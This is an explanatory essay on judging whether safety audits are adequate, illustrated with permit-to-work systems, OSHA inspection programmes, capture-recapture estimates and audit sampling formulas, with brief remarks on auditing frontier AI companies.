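# Judging whether audits of safety processes are adequate when the processes change faster than the audit cycle

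## What is an audit of a safety process, and what makes one inadequate?

In a safety audit, someone who does not run a safety process systematically examines whether it meets stated criteria. The process might be how a refinery authorises welding near a fuel line, or how a company decides that a new product is safe to release. Boards, regulators and people who live near a plant cannot watch such a process, so they rely on the auditor's conclusions. Yet several industrial disasters followed favourable audits. An audit can be inadequate because the auditor leaves out what matters or tests too little for the size of the risk. Its findings may also be sound when the auditor signs them but go out of date long before the next audit, which becomes more likely as an organisation changes its processes more often.

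### A permit system and its auditor

Maintenance on a plant that handles flammable or toxic material can illustrate how an audit works. Most jobs there need only an ordinary procedure, but for dangerous ones, such as welding, entering a vessel or cutting into a pipe full of hazardous liquid, many sites also require a permit to work. This document specifies what work a crew may do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives this description and warns that a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

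The British Ministry of Defence's *Permit to Work* (2026) is a typical set of rules. The senior person responsible for the site appoints a Sanctioning Officer in writing. The officer confirms that the precautions are in place, checks the site and signs the permit. A second person, the Person in Charge, must accept the permit, brief the crew and stay with the job. Work stops if that person leaves. The officer must also look for other live permits that could interfere with this one, check the site again when the job ends, and enter every permit in a register.

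An auditor of this system starts from criteria, which *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines as the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating the subject. That standard comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants and others who give formal opinions on an organisation's claims. The criteria for this system are already written in the Ministry of Defence's *Assurance Checklist* (2026), which turns the permit policy into 40 questions, each with spaces for the assessor's observations and an action plan.

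The auditor then gathers evidence, which the IAASB judges by quantity ("sufficiency") and quality ("appropriateness"). This means reading the register, sampling permits, talking to crews and visiting jobs in progress. *Common Elements*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, lists things to look for: complete forms, signatures from the whole work party, a permit writer with the right training, and no work beyond the authorised hours. An auditor can check much of this at a desk. But a complete form can still name the wrong pump. The failures listed in HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* include wrong information about the work, hazards that nobody recognised, and plant that the crew handed back in an unsafe state. To find these, the auditor has to visit the job or at least compare the form with a second record.

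The auditor then writes up a finding. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, training material for auditors of public programmes, divides a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. Suppose the auditor compares 40 welding permits with the control room's door log. The criterion is the ministry's rule that the officer checks the site at the start of the job. The condition is that for nine of the 40 permits, the log does not show the officer going out. The cause is that one officer was covering two areas during a shutdown. The effect is that a crew could have started welding on a line that still held gas.

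The last step of an audit is follow-up. The managers agree a remedy and a date, and the auditor later returns to check whether the remedy is in place and whether it fixed the problem. Both checks are needed because a new rota may exist while the same officer still signs from the same desk.

### Inspection, monitoring, testing and audit

Sites also check maintenance in other ways, which people often call audits. An inspection checks the state of a place or a piece of equipment at one moment, such as whether a valve has its lock on. In monitoring, the people who run the process check it themselves, as when the Sanctioning Officer drops in on a job halfway through. A product test checks how the equipment performs, for instance whether a gas detector goes off at the right concentration. An auditor examines how these checks are carried out and acted on, including whether anyone does the inspections,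 whether the spot checks ever find a fault, and what happens to a detector that fails. The ministry also separates these activities, requiring "monitoring (spot checks), periodic audit, and management review at least every three years".

Testing an AI model differs in the same way from auditing the company that built it. A test can show that the model refuses a dangerous request in the laboratory, but not who may release the model after a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term "abstraction errors" for the mistake of treating an evaluation of one component as enough to judge the whole organisation.

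Auditors also differ in whom they answer to. An internal audit function belongs to the organisation but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. The company may still hire outsiders to do some or all of the auditing, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, so "internal" refers more to whom the auditors report to than to who employs them. An external auditor comes from an independent body and usually writes at least partly for readers outside the organisation. Internal auditors can usually see more, and see it more continuously, but external auditors can more easily persuade people that they are independent. A manager who fills in the checklist for his or her own unit is doing a self-assessment, not an audit. The ministry's form has separate lines for the names of the accountable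 person and the assessor, but doesn't require them to be different people.

### Design and operation

A control is a step or device for preventing, detecting or limiting harm. An auditor has to establish two separate things about each control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether, over a period, people did carry it out and it worked.

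Suppose twelve crews want permits at seven in the morning and a proper site check takes twenty minutes. One officer needs four hours to do all the checks, so the last crew cannot start until eleven. With everyone waiting, the rule requiring the check is unlikely to be followed, even if it looks sound on paper. An auditor can discover this without looking at any signed permits. *Field Review of Permits*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, includes a question on whether the site estimates how long each permit takes and the maximum number that one issuer should handle. HSE likewise expects overload at the start of a shift, and recommends spreading the permits out or providing more authorisers at busy times.

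The opposite case, in which people follow a flawed procedure, is easier to miss. Suppose officers visit every site, but the procedure doesn't require them to look for other work nearby. A welder and a crew draining a fuel line could then end up side by side, each with a valid permit. An audit that sampled a thousand permits would find no violations, because everyone complied. It therefore makes sense to evaluate the procedure's design before checking compliance, since proof that people follow a rule is of little use if the rule misses the hazard.

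### Coverage, depth and timeliness

An audit of a safety process is adequate only if its coverage, depth and timeliness are all sufficient. Coverage is how much of what matters for safety the auditor examined. Depth is how much evidence the auditor gathered on each matter and how strong that evidence is. Timeliness is whether the findings still describe how the process runs.

Auditing standards have long had a term, audit risk, that is close to the first two. *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits* is a chapter from an edition of the US government's auditing rules that later revisions, including GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), have replaced. It defines audit risk as the possibility that conclusions are improper or incomplete, for example because the evidence was weak or the audit process inadequate. But a conclusion can be proper and complete when the auditor signs it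 and still mislead a reader six months later, so timeliness needs its own test. A permit audit can pass any two of the three tests and fail the other.

An auditor might pull 300 permits from last month's register, visit 50 live jobs and find almost no faults. The evidence is strong and fresh, but coverage is poor, because the register lists only jobs that had a permit. A fitter who opened a pipe without one will not appear in any sample from the register, however large. To find him, the auditor has to start from the maintenance work orders and look for matching permits. Organisational boundaries can also leave gaps in coverage. The ministry has each accountable person keep clear control over permits in his or her own area, and gives permits issued by contractors as an example of what falls outside it. Another body may well audit those, but if each auditor assumes that the other has done so,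 neither will audit them.

Lack of depth is harder to spot from the finished report. An auditor could answer every question on the checklist this week, including those on work orders and contractors, from one interview with the site manager and ten neatly completed forms. The report would cover every subject, and every answer would be current. But one of AIChE's questions is whether permit staff sign in the control room without going into the field, and a signature looks the same either way. To find out, the auditor would have to go out with the permit staff, ask the crews, or compare the signatures with the door log.

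Now suppose that the auditor did all of this properly in January, and that in March the site replaces its paper permits with an electronic system. HSE advises a risk assessment of the changeover and training in both the permit process and the software. The ministry sets conditions specific to electronic permits: users must authenticate themselves, nobody may issue a permit remotely without a site visit, the log of changes must be unalterable, and the site must have a fallback for outages. The January audit could not have tested any of these, and its report, though correct when issued, describes a system the site no longer uses. The audit criteria may also need review, because HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* focuses on paper permits and covers electronic methods only where possible.

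### Findings about a date, findings about a period

How far an audit finding can be generalized depends partly on whether it covers a single date or a period. "On 14 January the site had a written procedure, a competent officer and an up-to-date register" covers a single date. A finding like this suits questions about the design of a process, which an auditor can largely settle by reading documents and inspecting the site. "From January to December, officers checked the site before work began" covers a period, so it needs evidence from across the year. That includes the night shifts, the summer shutdown and the weeks when the usual officer was on leave, since a good result on one day in January is almost no evidence of what happened at those times.

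An auditor also needs records to support a finding about a period. The ministry has sites keep permits at the point of control for at least 30 days and then archive them for at least three years, so an auditor has plenty to sample. But a permit from eighteen months ago shows only that somebody signed it, and the auditor can no longer observe the visit.

An auditor describes the past, but the reader wants to know about the present and the coming months. Every fixed audit cycle (the time between one audit of a process and the next) therefore relies on the assumption that the process will stay roughly the same until the auditor returns. On a three-year cycle, the latest finding is on average a year and a half old when someone relies on it, and nearly three years old just before the next audit. The Ministry of Defence's wording leaves open whether three years is the limit for the audit or only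 for the management review. Preparation adds to the delay. Under the ministry's safety audit manual, *JSP 375 Vol 2* (2020), the team leader should contact the organisation about three months before the audit starts and give formal notice of the scope.

Little of this does harm when a permit system runs much as it did five years ago. The ministry's own permit policy, for example, had no new version between October 2020 and June 2026. But if a site changes its contractors, software and shift pattern every year, its latest audit is out of date for most of a three-year cycle.

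Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are even further from a steady state. Many have a safety framework, a published set of rules for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding on safeguards, and the processes behind those rules have to keep up with the models. Gomez and colleagues, citing 2024 work by the research group Epoch AI, put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so about three would fall between yearly audits. A new model may need new tests and safeguards, while outsiders keep finding ways around existing safeguards. Developers also adjust the models and the surrounding software between releases, and users change what they do with them. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's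 behaviour to decay fastest, followed by assurance about logging and access controls, and then assurance about governance.

### Adequate for whom?

Whether an audit is adequate depends on its purpose. The board of a chemical company that wants to know whether to hire more permit officers may need only a quick review that identifies the problem, because it can ask for more. A regulator deciding whether the site may keep handling toxic gas needs stronger evidence that does not depend on the company's word. The neighbours can neither question the auditor nor read the permits. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. That is reasonable where the details are sensitive, but the people least able to question a conclusion then also see the least evidence for it, so they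 depend heavily on a clear statement of how much confidence it deserves.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *glossary comparison 2024 global internal audit standards to 2017 standards* (2024) defines assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about a subject when compared with established criteria, and allows internal auditors to provide either limited or reasonable assurance. The IAASB distinguishes the two levels by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk that is still acceptable in the circumstances. The definitions give no percentage for either level, so the auditor has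 to judge how much risk is acceptable.

The wording of the auditor's conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion, for example that the site ran its permit system in line with the policy throughout the year. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether the work done turned up anything to suggest that the site did not. A board member in a hurry may not notice the difference, but how much reassurance "nothing came to our attention" provides depends on how much the auditor checked. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a full audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance and a review of them gives limited assurance, which provides less confidence but still some.

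Limited assurance is therefore not a defect in itself. A board can sensibly ask for it on a low-risk process, or as a first look at a new one. But the IAASB requires even limited assurance to raise its intended users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". If an auditor cannot reach the level of assurance the engagement calls for, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

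## How can one tell whether an audit checklist covers what matters?

An auditor cannot examine everything at a large site and usually works from a checklist, so anything the list omits will probably go unexamined. The number of questions is a poor guide to a checklist's quality, because a list of 200 can still miss a critical valve. To find out whether a list has missed something important, a reader needs to know where its questions came from.

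### From possible accidents to questions

One way to build a checklist is to begin with the accidents the site could have. The auditor lists the ways serious harm could occur, the controls against each, and the units or contractors that run those controls, and only then writes questions to test them. For a fire during welding near a fuel line, part of the result might look like this:

| Control | Who runs it | Question that tests it |
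|---|---|---|
| Draining and isolating the fuel line | Operations shift | On recent jobs, did the valves match the isolation sheet? |
| Testing the air for gas | Permit officer | How long before welding did someone take the reading, and did anyone repeat it after a break? |
| Fixed gas detector and alarm | Instrument workshop | What happened to the detectors that failed their last test? |
| Fire watch | Welding contractor | Who stays after the job ends, and how does the site know? |

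An auditor who checks only the permit system might never visit the instrument workshop, even though the crew's lives could depend on the work done there. Writing the list in this order also exposes gaps before testing starts. An accident with no control against it is a finding, and so is a control that nobody runs.

The first step, identifying what could go wrong, is the difficult one. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017), inspectors use the opening meeting to ask managers which catastrophic releases could happen and what controls are in place to prevent them. This is quick, but managers cannot describe an accident they have never thought of. An auditor should therefore also read the site's records of incidents and near misses, talk to operators and maintenance crews, and look at accidents in similar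 plants.

Many checklists are based on the clauses of a standard. The Ministry of Defence's 40 permit questions, for example, follow its own permit policy. OSHA's process safety standard, which governs American sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, has fourteen elements, including training, contractors, hot work permits and trade secrets. In an afternoon, an auditor can write a question or two for each element, and the site has to comply with all of them anyway. But the order and number of clauses have little to do with how much harm each one prevents. A site can truthfully answer yes to "Does the site have a written hot work procedure?" even if its gas detector doesn't work.

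Faults also cluster in a few clauses. According to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009), 18 specific requirements accounted for more than half of the violations at the first 14 refineries in a national inspection programme. Frequent faults are not necessarily dangerous, but this clustering suggests that giving every clause equal attention would waste much of an inspector's time. The clauses are still useful as a cross-check. If one of them matches no accident on the auditor's list, the auditor should find out why its drafters included it.

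### Weighting coverage by risk

Once each item on the list has an accident behind it, the auditor can give it a weight, for instance the chance of the accident if the control failed multiplied by the harm it would do. Risk-weighted coverage is then:

coverage = (summed weight of the items examined) ÷ (summed weight of all items)

Suppose a checklist has 20 items, weighted by risk. Eighteen are routine and have a weight of 1 each. The other two, the isolation of toxic gas lines and the emergency shutdown system, have a weight of 9 each. The auditor completes the routine items, most of them at a desk, but runs out of time for the other two. The audit has then covered 90% of the items (18 of 20) but only 50% of the total weight (18 of 36). A board told only that 90% of the checklist was completed would have accurate information but wouldn't know that the audit missed half the risk.

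The weights are judgements, and the coverage figure is sensitive to them. If the two heavy items deserve a weight of only 3, coverage rises to 18 out of 24, or 75%. It makes sense to fix the weights before the audit starts, when nobody yet knows which items will prove inconvenient, and to report coverage as a range. An item also counts as examined whether the auditor looked at one record or a thousand, so the coverage figure must be accompanied by a judgement about sample size.

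A more serious limitation is that the denominator includes only the items somebody thought to list. Suppose the site has another hazard, with a weight of 36, that is not on the checklist. An auditor who examines all 20 items will report 100% coverage even though half the site's risk remains unexamined, and no calculation based on the checklist alone can reveal the gap.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

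Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If many fish in the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers started using this method, called capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after people had inspected a document. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes the version for two inspectors, which could also work for two audit teams.

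Suppose two teams separately list the hazards at a site. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 hazards are half of the total, the total is 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different hazards between them. Both teams found 10 of these, only the first found another 10, and only the second found the other 5. That leaves about 5 that neither found.

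This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The teams work independently, so that one team's finding a hazard makes the other no more or less likely to find it.
- For a given team, every hazard is equally easy to find, though one team may be better than the other.
- Both teams look at the same site, and the site does not change between their visits.
- Someone can tell correctly when the two teams have found the same hazard.

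Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. El-Emam and Laitenberger derive the formula from an odds ratio, which here compares the second team's odds of finding a hazard that the first team found with its odds of finding one that the first team missed. If the ratio is α, then:

hazards that neither team found = α × (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

If the teams work independently, α is 1 and the estimate is 10 × 5 ÷ 10 = 5 undiscovered hazards. If they tend to notice the same things, α is greater than 1. At α = 4, the same findings would mean 20 undiscovered hazards.

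When two audit teams share a checklist, comparing their findings can underestimate the number of hazards. Suppose a site has 40 hazards, but the checklist leads to only 20 of them. Using the list, one team finds 16 hazards and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20, which is the number of hazards the checklist could reveal. The teams have found 19 between them and would conclude that one remained, when there are 21. Shared training or interviews with the same three managers would also make the estimate too low. So would the tendency of all teams, even those with nothing in common, to find the obvious hazards. It is better for one team to start from possible accidents and the other from, say, maintenance records and talks with the night shift.

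If the other assumptions fail, the estimate can instead be too high. For example, if the site installs new equipment after the first team leaves, the second team will find hazards that the first could not have found, which will shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate. The estimate also depends on correctly matching the hazards found by the two teams. If two of the ten shared hazards in the first example were really different ones, the overlap would be 8, the estimated total 37.5 and the number still unfound more than ten.

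Tests of the method on software have had mixed results. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings, with 30 defects each time and varying difficulty and skill. The most suitable estimator was Chapman's correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, giving 29.5 in the example above. Using it led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors no model is accurate enough, and that the underestimates are substantial.

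Both results may be right, because a poor estimate can still lead to a good decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors have found 20 of a document's 30 defects, and the company requires them to find at least 57%. A model that estimates the total at 24 overstates the share found (83% instead of 67%), but the document passes either way.

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single figure. For the two audit teams, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 23 to 36 hazards. Since the teams have already found 25, between 0 and 11 could remain, even if all the assumptions hold. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that few hazards remain.

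### OSHA's changing question lists

Before 2007, OSHA's process safety inspections were broad and open-ended, and took so much work that the agency did very few. It then began a programme to inspect every refinery under its jurisdiction, except members of a voluntary scheme for sites with good safety records. OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) gave inspectors a fixed list of questions, published with the directive, and a secret list that OSHA planned to redraw from a larger master list about every two to four weeks.

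Headquarters posted each new secret list on an internal website about a week before it took effect. Inspectors had to use the list in force on the day they opened the inspection and check every item on it. If an item did not apply to the unit they had chosen, they replaced it with the next one from a reserve list, in numerical order, so they could not swap an awkward question for an easier one. OSHA kept the lists secret because narrower inspections would let it visit more sites but might turn up fewer violations. If refineries also knew the questions, the results could make them look better than they were.

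OSHA tried a similar programme for chemical plants in 2009 and took it nationwide in 2011, this time without the published list. Inspectors used a small number of secret questions suited to the type of plant. The 2017 directive brought refineries into the same programme. It provides only for periodic updates to the questions, and the two lists in its worked example take effect more than eight months apart. In that time, staff at plants that OSHA has already inspected can easily tell other plants what to expect.

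*OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a presentation by an OSHA official, reports that refinery inspections under the programme had produced an average of 11.2 citations (formal notices of a violation), compared with 2.3 in process safety inspections before 2007. Chemical plant inspections had produced an average of 8.4, but that figure leaves out inspections that ended without a citation.

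Too much else changed at the same time to attribute the results to the changing questions. A refinery inspection took about 1,000 staff hours, and the inspectors had better training. Accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73% of the earlier inspections, while OSHA planned almost all the refinery inspections in advance. Refineries also faced published and secret questions together, and Marshall's figures do not separate the two. Comparing how the same refinery did on each set would be more informative, since much better results on the published questions would suggest that it had prepared for the test.

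The trend within the refinery programme is also hard to interpret. OSHA issued 348 citations at the first 14 refineries, about 25 each, which is more than twice the average that Marshall reports for the whole programme. Later refineries may have read the published questions and fixed their equipment, or they may only have learned to answer the questions well. The two sources may also count inspections differently.

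### Should the questions stay the same?

The simplest argument for a fixed checklist is that people forget things. At the end of a long week, even an experienced auditor may forget to ask about the fire watch, and a list makes that less likely. A fixed list also makes results comparable. If auditors ask different questions at two sites, or at one site in successive years, a board cannot tell whether fewer findings mean a safer site or an easier audit.

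Critics reply that a site that knows the questions can prepare for them. This is a problem when the site can satisfy a question without reducing the danger, but managers who repair their gas detectors because they know an auditor will test them have made the site safer. Writing a procedure is much easier than making sure that night crews follow it, so sites that expect questions about documents tend to respond by producing documents. In OSHA's experience, refineries and large chemical plants typically had extensive paperwork on process safety but had not put it into practice adequately. Investigators made a related criticism of BP's compliance-focused audits from before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

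Better questions can solve part of this. An auditee can answer "Is there a procedure for failed detectors?" by producing a document, but "Show me the last detector that failed and what you did about it" is hard to answer with paperwork alone. OSHA's secret questions come with guidance on interviewing workers and checking what happens in practice, as well as on reviewing documents. Some of the benefit that people attribute to changing the questions may come from asking harder ones.

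Changing the questions also has drawbacks. It makes audits harder to compare, although an auditor who draws the questions at random from a stable master list can still compare groups of sites over many audits. A site also cannot fix a problem in response to a question it has never seen. OSHA partly addresses this by publishing the areas in which refineries receive the most citations, so managers know the topics but not the exact questions. Internal auditors have more trouble keeping questions secret because their colleagues will tell each other what was asked. Choosing the unit or the records at the last minute may work better than hiding the questions.

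The objection I find hardest to answer in the literature applies to fixed and changing lists alike.

Checklist writers can include only what they already know to look for, which often comes from the last disaster. Chemical Processing's *Prepare for More Safety Inspections* notes, for example, that many of OSHA's refinery questions reflected issues around the Texas City accident.

Washington State inspected Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes under the same programme and cited the company for 17 "serious" violations, according to EHS Today's *L&I Finds Multiple Violations at Tesoro* (2009). ISHN's *Deadly Tesoro refinery blast caused by high temp hydrogen attack* reports that none of the deficiencies the state found concerned the heat exchanger that ruptured in April 2010, killing seven workers. Hot hydrogen had weakened the exchanger's steel, which is a known form of damage.

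The US Chemical Safety Board traced the omission to the inspectors' lack of expertise. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* explains that the team could not have identified this kind of damage. The state had four process safety specialists for hundreds of sites. Only one had significant refinery experience, and none had a background in metallurgy. Once the explosion had shown what to look for, California checked heat exchangers at 11 of its own refineries and found the risk under control, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Emphasis Program Confirms Refineries in Good Shape* (2010).

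An auditor can leave room for hazards that are not on the list. Marshall says OSHA's listed questions also led to many "off-script" citations, because inspectors noticed other problems while looking for the answers. Under the 2017 directive, inspectors can deal with hazards in plain view straight away, and if they suspect deficiencies elsewhere, they can widen the inspection after consulting the area director. But auditors notice only the hazards they can recognise, so a sensible audit would keep a fixed core of questions for comparison, draw others at short notice, and set aside time for someone who knows the technology well to look around without a list.

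### Is the list of processes complete?

Even good questions are of little use if the auditor does not know about the unit where the accident will happen. The audit universe is the full list of processes and units that an auditor could examine, and it grows as a site changes. A new production unit brings its own hazards, along with new contractors, software and handovers to existing units. Going from ten units to twelve raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 66. Somebody has to decide which of these pairs matter, although most will not.

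Growth also reduces the coverage of a finished audit. Suppose that in January an auditor examines items with a combined weight of 80 out of 100, and in March the site opens a new unit with a weight of 60. The January audit now covers 80 out of 160, so its coverage has fallen from 80% to 50%.

A site's management-of-change records, the obvious source of new checklist items, can be incomplete. Under this procedure, staff are supposed to review the hazards of a change before they make it. But Marshall's examples of citations include 47 changes to operating procedures, 58 changes to alarm settings, and seven heat exchangers added to a refinery's crude oil unit, all made without that review. An auditor who relied on the change records would not have learned of any of them. Plant drawings can also be missing or wrong. OSHA cited refineries 37 times for missing or incorrect piping diagrams.

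As with jobs done without a permit, the auditor can find what the inventory omits only by starting from the site or another record. Purchase orders, contractors' invoices, gate passes and software accounts are useful because people create them for reasons unrelated to safety and would have to make a deliberate effort to keep a new process out of all of them. Two such records can also replace the two teams in the capture-recapture estimate, provided that a process in one is no more likely than any other to appear in the second.

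OSHA does something similar when it chooses sites and when it inspects them. For the refinery programme, local offices started from a list of sites that had reported themselves to the Environmental Protection Agency and added any others they knew of. At a chemical plant, inspectors ask for a list of the chemicals on site with their maximum quantities, and may walk around to confirm it. If the list shows too little hazardous material for the standard to apply, the inspectors end the visit.

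The inventory should also list exclusions, each with a reason and a date, because a unit that the auditor left out when it was about to close may still be running two years later. Before each audit, the auditor can quickly test the inventory by picking ten things the site has bought, built or switched on since the last audit and checking whether they are listed. If three are missing, the auditor should correct the inventory before relying on any coverage figure based on it.

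## How much testing is enough for a given risk?

An auditor with a complete list of processes still has to decide how much to test each one. Checking ten permits may be enough for a process that can do little harm, but even a thousand may be too few for one that could kill a whole shift. Financial auditors have detailed rules for this choice, which start from audit risk, which for them is the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong.

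### The audit risk model

The usual model splits audit risk into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The current American definitions are in *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Inherent risk is how prone an item in the accounts is to serious error before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will neither prevent such an error nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests will miss it.

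An auditor can only estimate the first two, but can lower detection risk by doing more tests or better ones. Rearranging the equation gives the highest detection risk the auditor can allow:

allowable detection risk = acceptable audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose an auditor at a site that issues welding permits wants to know whether more than one job in 20 starts while the fuel line still holds gas, and will accept a 5% chance of missing this fault. In the storage yard, where few lines hold gas, the auditor puts inherent risk at 40% and control risk at 25%, which multiply to 10%. The allowable detection risk there is 5% ÷ 10%, or 50%. In the main process unit, inherent risk is 100% and control risk is 50%, so the allowable detection risk is only 10%. Under the sampling formula derived below, the auditor would need to check 14 random jobs in the yard and 45 in the process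 unit, and find that none started with gas in the line.

The obvious objection to the model is that its inputs are guesses. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard that took effect in 1983, includes a version of the model and a table of worked values. The table's headings describe the inputs as the auditor's "subjective assessment", and PCAOB cautions that the model is not a formula covering every factor. In one row, the auditor puts control risk at 10% and the chance that other tests miss the error at 30%. These multiply to 3%, already below the acceptable 5%, so detailed testing may be unnecessary. In a safety audit, an auditor who is too hopeful about the permit officers could therefore skip the test that would have exposed their failures. PCAOB limits this danger by requiring evidence from tests before an auditor relies on controls to rate control risk below the maximum.

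The three terms also depend on each other. Multiplying them is valid only if detection risk means the chance of missing the faults that got past the controls, and those faults are likely to be harder to find. For example, an auditor might find 80% of all faults but only 40% of those the permit officer missed, because both work from the same form. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 20%, using the auditor's 20% miss rate for all faults gives an audit risk of 2% (50% × 20% × 20%), but using the 60% miss rate for faults the officer missed gives the correct figure of 6% (50% × 20% × 60%).

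The model is therefore more useful for ranking areas than for measuring risk. Rough figures can show that the process unit needs more testing than the yard, but an auditor who told the board that the audit risk was exactly 5% would be claiming more precision than the figures support.

### Asking, watching, reading and repeating

How much an auditor learns from a test also depends on what kind of test it is. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks four kinds by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading documents, and repeating the control independently. For a gas test before welding, they might look like this:

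| Test | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks the permit officer when and how to test for gas | Whether the officer knows the rule, and what makes it hard to follow | Whether the officer follows it |
| Watching | Goes along on this morning's test | Whether the officer can do the test properly in the time available | What happens on a night shift with no auditor there |
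| Reading | Compares a year of permits with the readings stored in the gas meter | Whether someone took a reading before each job | Whether the probe was in the right pipe |
| Repeating | Takes a second reading with a different meter | Whether this morning's reading was correct | What the line held last March |

Asking people can be the quickest way to discover that a control doesn't work, though the PCAOB does not let an auditor conclude from asking alone that one does. If three welders separately mention that nobody tests for gas on Sundays, the auditor knows where to look next. The PCAOB also accepts that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working.

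The order of the middle two is debatable for safety audits. PCAOB's *AS 1105* points out that watching provides evidence only about the moment observed, and that people may behave differently when watched. Records can cover the whole year, and in accounting the record is often close to the control, as when a manager approves an invoice by signing it. But a permit officer's signature is separate from the site visit, so an hour in the field may provide better evidence than many signed forms. PCAOB also says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

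Repeating a control can miss a flaw in its design. If the written procedure puts the probe at the wrong end of the pipe, an auditor who follows it will get the same false reading as the officer.

PCAOB recommends a walkthrough to see how the steps fit together. The auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, usually combining all four kinds of test. On a permit site, the auditor would follow one job from the maintenance request to the closed permit and ask people at each step what they do when something goes wrong. A single job can reveal that a control is missing, but the auditor needs a sample to estimate how often crews skip a control that exists.

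### How many cases without a failure?

Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the auditor draws *n* cases at random from a large number. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the probability that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor chooses the highest failure rate he or she would tolerate, and wants a sample large enough that a control failing at that rate would rarely produce a clean result. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

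(1 − tolerable failure rate)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases, all without a failure. Other combinations give:

| Tolerable failure rate | Cases at 90% confidence | Cases at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
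| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

PCAOB gives a similar example. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, and one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk is too high. An auditor who wants to pass a control despite one failure needs 93 cases at 95% confidence, and should decide this in advance. If the auditor instead tests 59 cases and extends the sample to 93 only when one fails, a control with a 5% failure rate can pass at either stage. It would then pass about 7.5% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

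A clean sample does not show that a control never fails. If crews skip the gas test on 4% of jobs, an auditor has a 9% chance of drawing 59 good ones. At a site with 2,000 welding jobs a year, a 4% skip rate would mean 80 jobs without a test. It may help to choose the tolerable rate by asking how many untested jobs a year would be acceptable, since 5% sounds smaller than 100 jobs. Once that rate is set, the total number of jobs has virtually no effect on sample size unless it is very small, as PCAOB notes, so a sample of 59 would do for 20,000 jobs as well as for 2,000.

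The formula works only if every job in the period has the same chance of selection, so auditors cannot take all 59 from one quiet week. An auditor who wants a conclusion about night shifts needs a separate sample of night jobs. If a sample is spread over several versions of a process, the auditor may learn little about any of them. Auditors often, and sensibly, also pick out suspicious or unusually dangerous jobs, but the PCAOB does not allow them to project the results from those jobs to the rest.

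Some sampled records will be missing. If auditors cannot test an item any other way, the PCAOB ordinarily has them count it as a failure, so a site cannot improve its results by losing its worst permits.

The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure when they see one. If an auditor reading permits can spot only half of the skipped gas tests, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the sample needed rises from 59 permits to 119. If a skipped test looks the same on paper as a real one, the auditor can't detect it by reading more permits.

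### Rare disasters and rare decisions

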